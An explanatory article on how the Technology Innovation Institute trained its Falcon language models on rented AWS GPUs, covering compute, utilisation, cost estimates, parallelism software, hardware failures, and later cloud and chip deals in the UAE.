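# How Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute trained its Falcon models on rented cloud computers

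## The Falcon models and the size of their training runs

The Technology Innovation Institute (TII) is a research organisation owned by the government of Abu Dhabi, the capital emirate of the United Arab Emirates. It is the applied-research arm of the Advanced Technology Research Council, a public body for research and development. In 2023 TII released Falcon, a family of large language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict how a passage continues and can then answer questions, summarise documents or write code. TII trained the models on rented computers in the data centres of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. The largest run used up to 4,096 processors at once, all designed by the American company Nvidia.

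TII released an Arabic large model called Noor in April 2022, but Falcon was its first to draw wide attention abroad. The first generation has three models. Falcon-40B came out on 25 May 2023, according to *Falcon-40B*, an entry in the model database of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI. The smaller Falcon-7B appeared the same spring. AWS customers could run both from 7 June, according to *Technology Innovation Institute trains the state-of-the-art Falcon LLM 40B foundation model*, an AWS blog post by TII's project lead, Ebtesam Almazrouei. Falcon-180B followed on 6 September with a press release, TII's *Technology Innovation Institute Introduces World's Most Powerful Open LLM* (2023). All three are open-weight models, meaning that anyone who accepts the licence can download and run them.

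### Units of measurement

The number in each model's name is its parameter count, in billions. Parameters are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts. Text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the Falcon models share a fixed vocabulary of 65,024 tokens. During training, the model predicts each next token in a passage, and the training software then adjusts every parameter slightly to make the correct token more likely.

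Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). The totals are so large that TII states them in petaflop-days. One petaflop-day (PF-day) is the number of operations a machine performs in a day at 10^15 operations a second, or about 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP.

Cloud customers, however, pay by the GPU-hour, which is one hour's use of one graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip on which developers train most language models. The amount of compute a run gets from each GPU-hour depends on its utilisation, the share of the chip's theoretical peak speed that the run achieves. Time that a GPU spends waiting for data, or for results from other GPUs, counts towards the GPU-hours but adds no compute.

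### The published record

The basic figures come from *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (Almazrouei, Alobeidli and colleagues, 2023), TII's technical paper on how it built all three models. The A100 in the last column is the data-centre GPU that Nvidia introduced in 2020.

| Model | Release in 2023 | Training tokens | Compute (PF-days) | A100 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | spring | 1.5 trillion | 730 | 384 |
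| Falcon-40B | 25 May | 1 trillion | 2,800 | 384 |
| Falcon-180B | 6 September | 3.5 trillion | 43,500 | up to 4,096 |

Falcon-180B used more than fifteen times the compute of Falcon-40B, because it has 4.5 times as many parameters and TII trained it on 3.5 times as many tokens. The other two runs together used about 8% as much compute as Falcon-180B.

The smallest model in the table, Falcon-7B, was trained on more text than the middle one, Falcon-40B. When a user asked about this on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, in a thread titled *Is the 7B trained on 1.5 trillion tokens*, a reply written in the name of the developers called the choice "purely arbitrary". Falcon-40B was their first serious attempt at that scale, and they stopped at 1 trillion tokens because they mainly wanted to test their infrastructure, code and data. They trained Falcon-7B later, when 384 GPUs happened to be free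 for two weeks, and 1.5 trillion tokens was about as much as they could process in that time.

A standard rule of thumb allows a check on the compute column:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, one multiplication and one addition. Working backwards from the error to find out how each parameter should change takes about twice as many, or four. The rule leaves out the operations that compare the tokens of a passage with one another, but these add less than 3% for a model of Falcon-180B's shape processing passages of 2,048 tokens.

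For Falcon-180B the rule gives

6 × (180 × 10^9) × (3.5 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP,

or about 43,750 PF-days, within 1% of the published 43,500. Falcon-40B comes to 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP (2,780 PF-days) and Falcon-7B to 6.3 × 10^22 FLOP (729 PF-days).

The fit is so close that TII very probably calculated its PF-days with this same rule. If so, the agreement rules out a mistake in the table but shows little else. A better test would use a recorded quantity, such as the training time or the amount billed.

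### Utilisation

GPU-hours are such a quantity. The Decoder (2023), a technology news site, reported at the launch of Falcon-180B that the run had taken about 7 million of them. A single A100 would have needed some 800 years. Seven million GPU-hours are 2.52 × 10^10 GPU-seconds, so the average speed of each GPU was

(3.76 × 10^24 FLOP) ÷ (2.52 × 10^10 seconds) ≈ 1.49 × 10^14 operations a second,

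or 149 trillion. The A100's peak at the 16-bit precision that TII used is 312 trillion. Utilisation was therefore about 48%. If "about 7 million" covers anything from 6.5 to 7.5 million, the range is 45% to 51%.

That result is credible. In tests in late 2022, according to Almazrouei's AWS post, TII reached 166 trillion operations a second per GPU with a 147-billion-parameter model on 256 GPUs, and 173 trillion with a 13-billion-parameter model on 16. The full run was about a tenth slower than the 256-GPU test. Some slowdown is to be expected when a short trial turns into months of work on thousands of chips, with hardware faults and restarts. For comparison, *Compute-intensive models*, Epoch AI's table of the largest training runs, lists the 41–42% that Nvidia reported for its Nemotron-4 340B model, on newer chips. The compute and GPU-hours given for Falcon-180B are therefore consistent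 with each other, although it is unclear whether the 7 million GPU-hours include time lost to failures.

The same calculation for Falcon-40B is rougher, because the only record of how long training took is a round number. Microsoft's catalogue entry for the model, which condenses TII's own description, lists 384 A100s and two months. Sixty days on 384 GPUs is about 553,000 GPU-hours, which implies an average of about 121 trillion operations a second per GPU, or 39% of peak. But "two months" might well mean 50 days, which would raise utilisation to 47%, or 70 days, which would lower it to 33%. Almazrouei's post also describes the cluster as "up to" 48 servers of eight GPUs each. If it was smaller for part of the time, TII used fewer GPU-hours and utilisation was higher.

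According to the model card (the fact sheet that developers publish with a model) on Hugging Face's *Falcon-7B* page, Falcon-7B was trained on 384 GPUs for about two weeks in early March 2023. That works out to about 129,000 GPU-hours and 44% of peak. TII's engineers may have been getting better at using the GPUs efficiently, but the dates are too vague to show whether the figures of 39%, 44% and 48% reflect steady improvement.

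### The number of GPUs and the length of the run

Published counts of the GPUs used to train Falcon-180B differ by almost a thousand. In a June 2023 post, written while the run was still in progress, Almazrouei gave the count as 3,136 A100s in 392 servers. A later AWS post, *Falcon 180B foundation model from TII is now available*, gives "approximately 4K", and a press release on the business news site Zawya gives "nearly 4,000". The technical paper and TII's model card on Hugging Face both give "up to 4,096".

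These numbers are compatible because the cluster grew during training. Almazrouei and colleagues planned for growth from the start, and they thank AWS staff in their acknowledgements for helping them "eventually scale" to 4,096 GPUs. TII spread each copy of the model over 64 GPUs and, at full size, trained 64 copies in parallel, for a total of 4,096. A cluster of 3,136 could hold 49 copies. The two AWS-related figures near 4,000 look like approximations of the final size.

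Dividing seven million GPU-hours by 4,096 GPUs gives 1,709 hours, or 71 days. This is the minimum length of the run, because it assumes that the full cluster was in use throughout.

Training began in "early 2023", according to the model card, and the whole series was finished within the first half of that year, according to the paper. The run therefore lasted at most six months, and 7 million GPU-hours over six months is an average of only about 1,600 GPUs. Taking the AWS post at its word and assuming that TII had never used more than 3,136 GPUs before June also gives a tighter minimum. Thirty days of June at the full 4,096 GPUs would account for 2.9 million GPU-hours, and the other 4.1 million would have taken at least 54 days on the smaller cluster, for a total of 84 days. On that assumption, the run lasted between twelve weeks and six months, and the public record does not allow a closer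 estimate.

Multiplying the headline figure of 4,096 GPUs by the whole first half of 2023 gives nearly 18 million GPU-hours, two and a half times the reported total. A cost estimate based on that result would be too high by the same factor.

### The cost

AWS rents A100s in servers of eight, called p4d, so the seven million GPU-hours in Falcon-180B's final run equal 875,000 server-hours. At the 2023 list price of $32.77 an hour for a p4d hired on demand in the United States, the run would cost about $29 million. A customer who committed to a full year paid about $19.22 an hour, which would lower the cost to about $17 million. At the same two prices, Falcon-40B's 69,000 server-hours would cost between $1.3 million and $2.3 million.

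The only published estimate is lower. Epoch AI lists Falcon-180B at 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP and $10 million in 2023 dollars. The gap arises mostly because Epoch AI estimates what the run would cost somebody who owned the machines. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) describes the method. The method starts with the purchase price of the chips, servers and networking, assumes that about 72% of that value is left after a year, counts the value the hardware loses during training, and adds the cost of electricity. When Cottier and colleagues priced models at public cloud rates instead, the costs were about twice as high on average. For Falcon-180B the ratio is between 1.7 and 2.9, depending on the discount, but it is imprecise because Epoch AI rounds its dollar figures heavily.

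Cottier and colleagues prefer the owner's cost because most leading developers either own their hardware or rent it under private agreements, so public prices overstate what they pay. TII rented its GPUs, so rent is the right measure of its cost. But a customer that rents thousands of GPUs for months is in a good position to bargain, so public prices probably overstate what TII paid too. Neither TII nor AWS appears to have published the contract price. The on-demand figure of $29 million is best treated as a ceiling, and TII probably paid much less. A bill of between $10 million and $20 million seems most likely, but that estimate is a judgement based on what large cloud customers usually pay, not on any document from TII or AWS.

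The final run is only part of the expense. Developers also pay for test models, false starts and smaller versions. TII trained many models of 1 and 3 billion parameters to settle its choice of data and design, typically on 32 to 64 A100s for a night or a few days. Cottier and colleagues estimate that developing a model takes between 1.2 and 4 times the compute of its final run. They base this range on GPT-3, OPT-175B and BLOOM, three earlier models of about Falcon-180B's size, and on Meta's use of its computers. Salaries are a further expense. In the four projects they fully budgeted, research staff accounted for 29% to 49% of the total cost when company shares were counted as pay, and 19% to 33% when they were not.

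## Training on AWS step by step

TII's engineers had to decide what kind of computer to train on before they began writing their training software. They started on the software in August 2022 and began the first Falcon run that December, according to Almazrouei and colleagues.

### Renting the machines

Runs of this size usually used a dedicated supercomputer, whose processors share a very fast private network. TII chose AWS because it expected to get more training for its money. Each AWS p4d server had eight A100 GPUs with 40 GB of memory each. Nvidia also made an 80 GB version, but TII found the smaller one easier to obtain and better value. Servers with only four GPUs, common in data centres with limited power, ran more slowly because TII's software split each layer of a model across the GPUs in one server and worked better with eight pieces than with four.

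The saving came with a slower network. Amazon's p4d servers launched with 400 gigabits per second (Gbps) of bandwidth each, or 50 Gbps per GPU (Amazon, 2020). The best A100 clusters had 200 Gbps per GPU over InfiniBand, a networking technology with very short delays. According to Almazrouei and colleagues, the lower bandwidth had a limited effect on speed for models up to Falcon-180B's size. The longer delay before each message arrived slowed training more, especially for small models. AWS has since removed most of this disadvantage. It now offers eight-GPU servers with 6,400 Gbps, sixteen times as much per GPU as the p4d (AWS, 2026).

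TII also found that all the GPUs in a run had to share one spine (the top layer of switches in a data centre's network), because runs across several spines were unreliable. This was true even though AWS advertises the network of its large GPU clusters as "nonblocking", which means that servers can exchange data at full speed without slowing one another down. TII therefore could not enlarge its cluster with free GPUs under other spines. AWS later built this rule into HyperPod, a service for large training runs that places each group of servers under one spine, according to HKU SPACE's *Accelerate pre-training of Mistral’s Mathstral model with highly resilient clusters* (2024), a copy of an AWS post.

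### Preparing and storing the data

TII started, monitored and paid for its jobs through Amazon SageMaker, AWS's managed service for machine learning. The first jobs turned petabytes of web pages into training text, using ordinary processors rather than GPUs. The largest that Almazrouei mentions ran on 257 servers with a total of 18,504 virtual CPUs and 37 terabytes (TB) of memory. Many of the jobs ran as hundreds of separate workers that never exchanged data, so a slow network could not delay them.

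TII took its raw text from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Its software dropped adult sites by their addresses, extracted the text of each page, set aside pages not in English, and removed repetitive or machine-generated text and then duplicates. About 12% of the archive remained as English training text. The two accounts of this work differ on how TII used machine learning. Almazrouei's post mentions machine-learning classifiers that filtered out profanity, but Almazrouei and colleagues write that they used machine learning only to identify languages, because such filters can introduce or amplify bias. Their technical paper describes the filtering in much more detail and is the better guide.

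Large clusters usually read their training text from a shared file system, a set of storage servers that every machine can use like a local disk. TII judged such systems expensive and hard to maintain, so it streamed the text directly from Amazon S3, AWS's general storage service. Streaming was practical because the data rate was low. With a vocabulary of 65,024 tokens, TII could store each token in two bytes, so Falcon-180B's 3.5 trillion tokens took up about 7 TB. Even if the run lasted only the minimum of 71 days, the cluster needed little more than one megabyte of new text per second.

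Checkpoints were a heavier load. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model and its training state that lets a run resume after it stops. TII regularly saved several terabytes of checkpoints to S3 and had to load them back quickly after a failure, while thousands of rented GPUs sat idle. TII wrote its own code for reading from S3, and Almazrouei calls the speed "satisfactory" but gives no figure.

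A shared file system would also have been risky. *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes the trouble Hugging Face had with one on a later 384-GPU run. According to *Smol Training Playbook Reading Note* (2025), a summary of that guide, the storage system deleted parts of the 24 TB dataset during the run to free space, and training slowed sharply while the cluster fetched them again from S3. The engineers moved the data to disks inside the servers. S3 can therefore be a bottleneck too, so TII's loader had to be good enough to avoid it.

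### Dividing the model among the GPUs

Falcon-180B is far too large for one GPU. The simplest solution is fully sharded data parallelism, in which each GPU processes its own passages of text but stores only a slice of the model. Before a GPU computes a layer, it collects the missing slices of that layer from all the other GPUs. Developers like the method because it requires few changes to the model's code, but TII found that it scaled poorly on AWS.

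Zhang, Chiu and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, had already explained why in *MiCS* (2022). They timed a 10-billion-parameter model and found that collecting the slices could take 2.85 times as long as the calculation in the prediction phase. The delays grew with the number of GPUs in each exchange. They then kept each full copy of a model within a small group of GPUs. On A100 servers with the same 400 Gbps network as TII's, this made training up to 2.74 times as fast as with DeepSpeed, Microsoft's widely used software for the fully sharded method.

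Their formula for the traffic shows how badly the method would have suited Falcon-180B. With *n* GPUs and a model that occupies *M* bytes, each GPU has to transfer

3 × M × (n − 1)/n bytes

every time it works through a batch of text. At two bytes per parameter *M* is 360 GB, so the total is nearly 1,080 GB. A p4d server's network carries at most 50 GB a second. Even if every piece of data entered each server only once, the transfers would take about 22 seconds. At the run's average speed, the full cluster finished an entire training step, calculation included, in about 7 seconds. Besides, one step covered 2,048 passages, so with 4,096 GPUs half of them would have had no passage to work on.

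TII therefore wrote its own software, Gigatron, to control which GPUs exchanged data and how often. Almazrouei and colleagues credit the code to two engineers, Baptiste Pannier and Daniel Hesslow, and say TII wrote it because of the limitations of open-source software at the time. AWS already had its own library for splitting large models, which TII's paper does not discuss. *Amazon SageMaker Model Parallelism* (2021) reports that in tests on 16 p4d servers, the library beat DeepSpeed by 39% on one 10-billion-parameter model and lost by 15% on another.

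Gigatron divides a run in three ways at once. Tensor parallelism splits the matrices inside every layer among the eight GPUs of a server. The GPUs have to combine their partial results within each layer, which is practical only over the fast links inside one server. Pipeline parallelism gives successive groups of layers to different servers. Falcon-180B's 80 layers were split into eight groups, so each server held ten layers, and the network between servers had to carry only the results passed from one group to the next. Gigatron reduced this traffic by a factor of eight by having each GPU send an eighth of the result and the receiving server put the pieces together over its internal links. Data parallelism copies the whole arrangement. Each copy processes different passages, and at the end of a step the copies average their gradients, the numbers used to adjust each parameter.

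| Model | GPUs per layer (tensor) | Stages (pipeline) | Copies (data) | Total GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 1 | 2 | 192 | 384 |
| Falcon-40B | 8 | 4 | 12 | 384 |
| Falcon-180B | 8 | 8 | 64 | 4,096 |

Pipelines waste some time. The last stage has nothing to do until the first results reach it, and the first stage runs out of work before the last one finishes. With *p* stages and *m* passages per copy, processed one at a time, the idle share is

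(p − 1)/(m + p − 1).

Falcon-40B had 96 passages per copy and four stages, so its GPUs idled for about 3% of each step. On its full cluster, Falcon-180B had 32 passages per copy and eight stages, which raised the idle time to 18%. Some schedules shorten the wait, but TII saw no gain from them once a copy had more than 64 passages to process, and decided against them. Under the published layout, Falcon-180B had more than 64 passages per copy only while its cluster had fewer than 2,048 GPUs. The extra idle time may be one reason the full run was slower than the early tests.

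The larger test reached 166 trillion operations a second per GPU. Much of the speed in those tests came from FlashAttention, which compares the tokens in a passage without storing the full table of comparisons. TII also wrote its own code for multiplying matrices. Almazrouei calls the results the fastest known in the cloud at the time. That is doubtful for the larger test, because Zhang and colleagues had reported over 170 trillion months earlier, with a 100-billion-parameter model on 512 A100s at AWS. But their method saves memory by doing part of the calculation twice. If they counted the repeated operations, their useful speed was nearer 128 trillion, and TII's claim holds.

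### Fitting the model into memory

GPUs with 40 GB were good value only if the model fitted into them, and the parameters themselves take up a small part of the space. During training, Gigatron kept each parameter and its gradient as two-byte numbers. The optimizer, the part of the software that updates the parameters, needed more precise four-byte versions of both, along with two running averages of past gradients. For each parameter that comes to

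2 + 2 + 4 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 20 bytes,

or 3,600 GB for Falcon-180B, the entire memory of 90 A100s. But each copy of the model had only 64 GPUs, with 2,560 GB between them.

The optimizer accounts for 16 of the 20 bytes, and in ordinary data parallelism every copy of the model stores the same 16. Gigatron used optimizer sharding instead, which gives each of the 64 copies responsibility for one sixty-fourth of the optimizer's data. The requirement falls to

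4 + 16/64 = 4.25 bytes per parameter,

or 765 GB, about 20 GPUs' worth. Spread over the 64 GPUs of a copy, this is 12 GB each, and the other 28 GB can hold activations, the intermediate results that the software needs for working out the gradients. Falcon-40B would have fitted without sharding, at 25 GB per GPU. With it, the figure was below 7 GB.

With sharding, the GPUs end each training step by adding up their gradients so that each receives only the totals for its own share of the parameters, updates those parameters, and sends the new values to the other copies. This moves the same amount of data over the network as sending all the totals to every copy. Almazrouei and colleagues measured no loss of speed at any model size from 1 billion to 180 billion parameters, and the memory freed by sharding let them process more text at a time, which made training faster. They also halved the memory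 that each layer used, again without slowing training, by recalculating some activations that took little computation instead of storing them.

### Mapping the network and enlarging the cluster

The layout works best when few network switches separate the servers that exchange the most data. A supercomputer's operator can tell users where each machine is, but AWS did not disclose this, so TII measured it.

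Gigatron tested the bandwidth between every pair of servers. A cluster of 512 servers has 130,816 pairs, too many to test one after another, but 256 pairs can run at the same time without sharing a server, so the tests take only 511 rounds. The software then compared the measured distances with those in an ideal layout, and used a mathematical technique called optimal transport to find a good match between servers and positions. AWS's *Introducing the Instance Topology API for ML and HPC workloads* (2023) describes a tool, released on 14 November 2023, after the Falcon runs, that shows how near a customer's servers are to one another. Customers therefore no longer have to rely only on their own measurements. Two years later, according to AWS's *Introducing the Capacity Reservation Topology API* (2025), the company extended the service to reserved machines that the customer has not yet started.

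TII also expected to obtain more GPUs during training. Most software of the time tied a checkpoint to the exact arrangement of GPUs that had written it. With such software, moving from 49 copies of Falcon-180B to 64 would have changed every GPU's share of the optimizer and made the old checkpoints unreadable without conversion. Gigatron's checkpoints could load into any arrangement, so TII could stop the run, add servers and continue. Starting with fewer GPUs was little disadvantage anyway, because TII raised the amount of text per step gradually over the first 100 billion tokens, so there was less work to divide among GPUs at the beginning.

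### Hardware failures and loss spikes

In one day, 4,096 GPUs accumulate more than 11 years of use, so faults that are rare on one machine become routine. Most of the hardware failures came from A100s with corrupted memory. Some of these GPUs kept running without reporting an error and returned results that were not valid numbers. Because the GPUs constantly combine their results, one bad chip can spoil the whole calculation.

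SageMaker made faulty servers harder to avoid. It assembled a cluster for each job and released it afterwards, so that TII paid only for the time it used. After every restart, TII received a new selection of servers and could not tell whether a machine that had failed the day before was among them. Almazrouei and colleagues therefore tested the hardware at each start with large matrix multiplications and simple exchanges of data. During training, they monitored the traffic between GPUs for invalid numbers and traced them to the server responsible.

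A stalled run was expensive too, since the full cluster cost nearly $17,000 an hour at list price. TII set alarms in CloudWatch, AWS's monitoring service, to alert its staff when GPU, processor or memory use fell below a threshold. These alarms missed cases when the machines looked busy but training had stopped advancing. For those, Almazrouei explains, an alarm started a small program that read the training logs and shut the job down if it found certain errors or no new entries. Developers still use similar safeguards. For its Trinity Large model, the American company Arcee kept spare servers ready and set an alert to go off if three minutes passed without a completed training step, according to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026).

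Training can also go wrong on healthy hardware. In a loss spike, the model's prediction error suddenly jumps and may not come down by itself. TII went back to the last checkpoint before the spike, skipped the next billion tokens and resumed training. It also found that many web-based monitoring tools display only a sample of the measurements, which can hide a spike, so it built its own viewers.

Almazrouei and colleagues count nine spikes "during the training of both the 40B model and the 180B model", which could mean nine in total or nine in each. Either way, little text was lost, since nine billion tokens are 0.9% of Falcon-40B's training data and less than 0.3% of Falcon-180B's. TII had accepted some risk of spikes by choosing high learning rates, which make each correction to the parameters larger. The developers later thought the rates were probably higher than ideal, but they considered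 this a fair trade-off because recovery was easy. Partway through training Falcon-180B, they also tightened the limit on unusually large corrections. Spikes returned in TII's next generation. Malartic, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) report in *Falcon2-11B Technical Report* that they again rewound training and skipped data. They attributed the spikes to the model having many layers for its width.

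### What AWS supplied and what TII built

AWS provided the servers, network and storage, along with services for starting jobs, billing and alarms. Its staff also advised TII. TII wrote Gigatron and the code for reading from S3, measuring the network, testing the hardware and determining when to stop a stalled job. It also built a launcher that packaged TII's code and started a job with a single command.

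In a June 2023 press release, reproduced in CXOToday's *TII trains its state of the art LLM Falcon 40B on AWS*, AWS described SageMaker as a fully managed service that left TII free to work on training methods instead of infrastructure. AWS also said it helped to reduce interruptions. TII did not have to buy, install or repair machines, but its engineers still spent much of their effort on infrastructure, including finding faulty GPUs and working out where their servers were. AWS later sold a product, HyperPod, that does some of this work. It regularly checks GPUs and networks and automatically replaces defective servers, according to Futurum Group's *Amazon SageMaker HyperPod Claims 40% Reduction in AI Training Time*.

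Many of the details about SageMaker come from Almazrouei's post, a joint account by a seller and its customer, who both had reason to present the project as a success. The post mentions that TII adapted its software to the network but leaves out three complaints that appear in the technical paper: AWS withheld the network's layout, runs across several spines were unreliable, and restarts brought back anonymous servers. TII wrote that paper about its own work, so its praise for Gigatron also calls for some caution, but TII had no obvious motive to invent faults in a service it had chosen.

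### Where the training ran

No available source, including the technical paper, the model card and AWS's posts, names the AWS region (the group of data centres) where the training took place. The regions listed in the press release, among them Ohio, London and Seoul, are where customers could run the finished Falcon-40B.

The type of server does not show where Falcon was trained. AWS first offered the p4d in Northern Virginia and Oregon, then added Ireland in January 2021 and Ohio and Tokyo that March, according to its *Amazon EC2 P4d Instances now available* (2021). AWS opened data centres in the UAE in 2022, so training there is conceivable, but none of these announcements places p4d servers there. In an interview for Cabral's *UAE-made AI models helping put Middle East on global tech map* (2024), the head of AWS's data centres praised Falcon but did not say where it had been trained. The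 single-spine requirement implies that each run took place at one site. An American site seems most likely because AWS had offered the p4d there longest, but that is a guess.

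## Cloud partners and Abu Dhabi's chip purchases

Abu Dhabi has both rented and bought AI chips, through different organisations. TII rented GPUs from AWS and later from Google, while the main buyer is G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company with ties to the state.

### Speed and cost

Renting spared TII from building a data centre, so it could begin the first Falcon run only four months after starting on its software. Buyers in 2023 had to compete for Nvidia's H100, the successor to the A100. TechSpot, a technology news site, reported that Nvidia was due to ship about 550,000 H100s that year, most of them to American technology companies.

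Buying also takes much more money upfront. An H100 cost about $40,000 in 2023 and has roughly 3.2 times the peak speed of an A100 at 16-bit precision. About 1,300 H100s would therefore have matched Falcon-180B's full cluster, and the chips alone would have cost about $52 million. Rent for the final run cost at most $29 million at list prices. But a buyer would have kept the chips and could have trained the next model on them.

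Buying chips costs less than renting them only if the owner keeps them busy enough. Cottier and colleagues found that cloud prices were about twice owners' costs, counting only the hours a run uses, but idle chips lose value too. At that ratio, an owner has to use the chips about half the time to spend less than a renter, leaving aside staff and buildings. For Falcon-180B, the ratio is between 1.7 and 2.9, so the threshold is between about a third and three-fifths of the time.

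TII's demand was probably too uneven for that. It used up to 4,096 A100s for Falcon-180B, but only 1,024 for most of the training of its next model, Falcon 2 11B. A cluster bought for the larger run would have been three-quarters idle during most of the smaller one unless other researchers used it.

### AWS as host and sales channel

TII continued to train its models on AWS after Falcon-180B. Falcon 2 11B, released in May 2024, was "built exclusively on Amazon SageMaker", according to Shivagami Gugan, a chief technologist at AWS. She is quoted in Intel's *Technology Innovation Institute Democratizes GenAI in Public, Private, and Academic Settings* (2024), a case study about running the finished model on Intel processors. The eight-GPU A100 servers in the technical report by Malartic and colleagues are consistent with her description.

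The latest model for which TII appears to name AWS as the host is Falcon Mamba 7B, from August 2024. It uses the Mamba design, which processes text without comparing each token with all the earlier ones. According to TII's model card, training took roughly two months on AWS's SageMaker service, using an average of 256 H100s in 32 p5 servers. The technical paper, *Falcon Mamba* (Zuo, Velikanov and colleagues, 2024), gives the same number of GPUs but does not name the host, so the attribution to AWS relies on the model card.

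AWS also offers the finished models to its customers. In June 2023 it added Falcon-40B to SageMaker JumpStart, a catalogue of models that customers can install on servers they rent from AWS. AWS's *Falcon 40B foundation model from TII available on SageMaker JumpStart* (2023) lists translation, question answering and summarising as typical uses. Falcon-180B joined the catalogue that September. Falcon 2 11B followed in May 2024 and the Falcon 3 models in February 2025, according to AWS News Feed's *TII Falcon-H1 models now available on Amazon Bedrock Marketplace* (2025). Because the models are open-weight, AWS gains mainly by selling the computer time customers use to run them.

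On 21 May 2025, TII, AWS and AI71, an Abu Dhabi company that builds AI products for businesses and governments, announced a wider agreement. TII's newest models would go on sale through Bedrock Marketplace, another AWS catalogue, where developers could access them over the internet and pay for what they used. TII and AWS would also do joint research in cryptography, including fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on data without decrypting it, and multi-party computation, in which several organisations calculate a result together without showing one another their data. AWS would help AI71 develop products and add AWS-backed executive certificates to its training programmes.

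The announcement (Amazon, 2025) contains no promise of GPUs for training new Falcon models. Its main commercial result came on 10 September 2025, when AWS put Falcon-H1 on Bedrock Marketplace and JumpStart. Nikoo lists six versions, with 0.5 billion to 34 billion parameters, in *TII Falcon-H1 models now available on Amazon Bedrock Marketplace*.

### The move to Google Cloud

By the time of that agreement, TII was also training models with a competitor, Google Cloud. Google Cloud's undated customer story *TII* says the institute looked for a new provider when it began work on its next generation of models, and started training them on Google's machines in 2024. It first used A3 Mega servers, which contain H100s, and later began using A3 Ultra servers with the H200, a version of the same chip with more and faster memory.

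Google does not name the models, but it puts the amount of text at more than 14 trillion tokens. That is over twice the 5.8 trillion that TII used for Falcon Mamba, so Google must be describing later work, most likely Falcon 3, the next numbered generation.

Hakim Hacid, the chief researcher at TII's AI centre, says Google's available computing power and its engineers' expertise attracted TII. Price may also have mattered, because Google's scheduling service let TII book large clusters for short periods without paying for servers that stood idle for months. TII also adopted Google's Managed Lustre, a shared file system of the kind it had avoided at AWS.

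Google says the new set-up gave twice the GPU utilisation that a managed service would have given. Falcon-180B reached about 48% of its chips' peak speed on SageMaker, a managed service. Doubling that would give 96%, which no large training run achieves. Google probably means something different by utilisation, such as the share of rented GPUs that have a job to run.

Google also says TII has followed a multi-cloud strategy since the start of the Falcon programme "to ensure resilience and independence". The training record does not support that date. TII trained the three original models on AWS, followed by Falcon 2 11B and Falcon Mamba, and no source reports an earlier Falcon run with another provider. The strategy may have covered other kinds of work, or TII may have planned it long before finding a second provider.

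In the May 2025 announcement, AWS still described the Falcon models as "trained on AWS infrastructure". That is accurate for the models up to Falcon Mamba, but the phrase is too general to show where TII trained the later ones. On an undated page introducing a talk by Hacid, AWS also describes itself as TII's partner in developing Falcon. AWS may have hosted more training after 2024, but TII's continued sales through AWS are not evidence that it did.

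### The purchases reported in 2023

In August 2023 the *Financial Times* reported that Saudi Arabia and the UAE were buying thousands of Nvidia chips. An unnamed person familiar with Abu Dhabi's thinking told the newspaper that the UAE wanted to "own and control its own computational power and talent" and to avoid depending on China or the United States. OODA Loop, a news and analysis site, reproduces the opening of the story.

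The published accounts give a specific number only for Saudi Arabia, at least 3,000 H100s. The buyer was King Abdullah University of Science and Technology, which expected delivery by the end of 2023, according to Data Center Dynamics, a trade news site. At $40,000 each, the chips were worth about $120 million. For the UAE, the accounts give only "thousands" of chips, without naming the buyer or specifying how many were H100s.

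It is unclear whether the UAE bought all of its chips. The opening that OODA Loop reproduces says the UAE had "secured access to" thousands of chips, which could include rented ones. Data Center Dynamics and TechSpot write that the UAE had bought chips, and TechSpot adds that a new batch was for further AI projects.

The story does not show that TII owned the chips that trained Falcon. TII had finished training the first three models on AWS's servers before the story appeared, and TechSpot mentions the new batch separately from the 384 A100s used for Falcon-40B. The new chips could have gone to TII for later research or, equally, to G42 or another state body.

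In July 2023, G42 announced a deal worth about $900 million with Cerebras, an American chip company, for AI supercomputers built in the United States. Those machines used Cerebras's own chips, so they cannot account for the Nvidia purchases.

### The US–UAE chip deal

In May 2025, Hawkins, Leonard and Bartenstein reported in *U.S. mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips* that the U.S. and UAE governments were negotiating a deal to let the UAE import 500,000 of the most advanced chips a year until 2027. One-fifth would go to G42 and the rest to American companies building data centres in the UAE.

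G42's share would be 100,000 chips a year. Over the life of the deal, the company could buy computing power equal to 1 million to 1.5 million H100s, about four times what earlier American rules would have allowed. Three years of purchases would total only 300,000 chips, so the estimate appears to count each new chip as three to five H100s.

Some in Washington opposed the plan because of G42's past ties to the Chinese company Huawei. Some officials feared that chips might reach China through the UAE, or that Chinese developers might use them over the internet. G42 had agreed to give up Huawei's equipment to win a $1.5 billion partnership with Microsoft, but some Pentagon officials doubted that it would cut its ties to China completely. John Moolenaar, the senior Republican on the House committee on China, called for safeguards before any deal went ahead.

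The two governments reached a framework agreement that month. The presidents of both countries attended the unveiling of a planned data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi with 5 gigawatts (GW) of power capacity, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). G42 was to lead the project with American partners, starting with 1 GW.

That first gigawatt is called Stargate UAE. In October 2026, EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* still gave 2026 as the expected opening date for the first 200 megawatts. IT Business Net's *Abu Dhabi’s 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power Than the Country* (2026), a press release from 17 November, also treats the opening as pending, and no public report appears to have confirmed it since. Eighteen months after the unveiling, the campus had no confirmed capacity in service, whereas TII had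 written its software and trained all three original Falcon models on rented machines in less than a year.

In September 2026, six people told Reuters that the UAE was revising the 5 GW project after the war with Iran, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). The country would build a network of smaller, fortified sites instead of a single campus of ten square miles, according to a summary of the Reuters report in *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026). A month later, Nvidia said that AI plans in the region had not changed (Combs, 2026, *AI plans 'have not changed' in Middle East despite Iran conflict*). Both accounts could be true if the UAE still wants the same number of chips but intends to spread them out, though Nvidia also has an interest in reassuring its customers.

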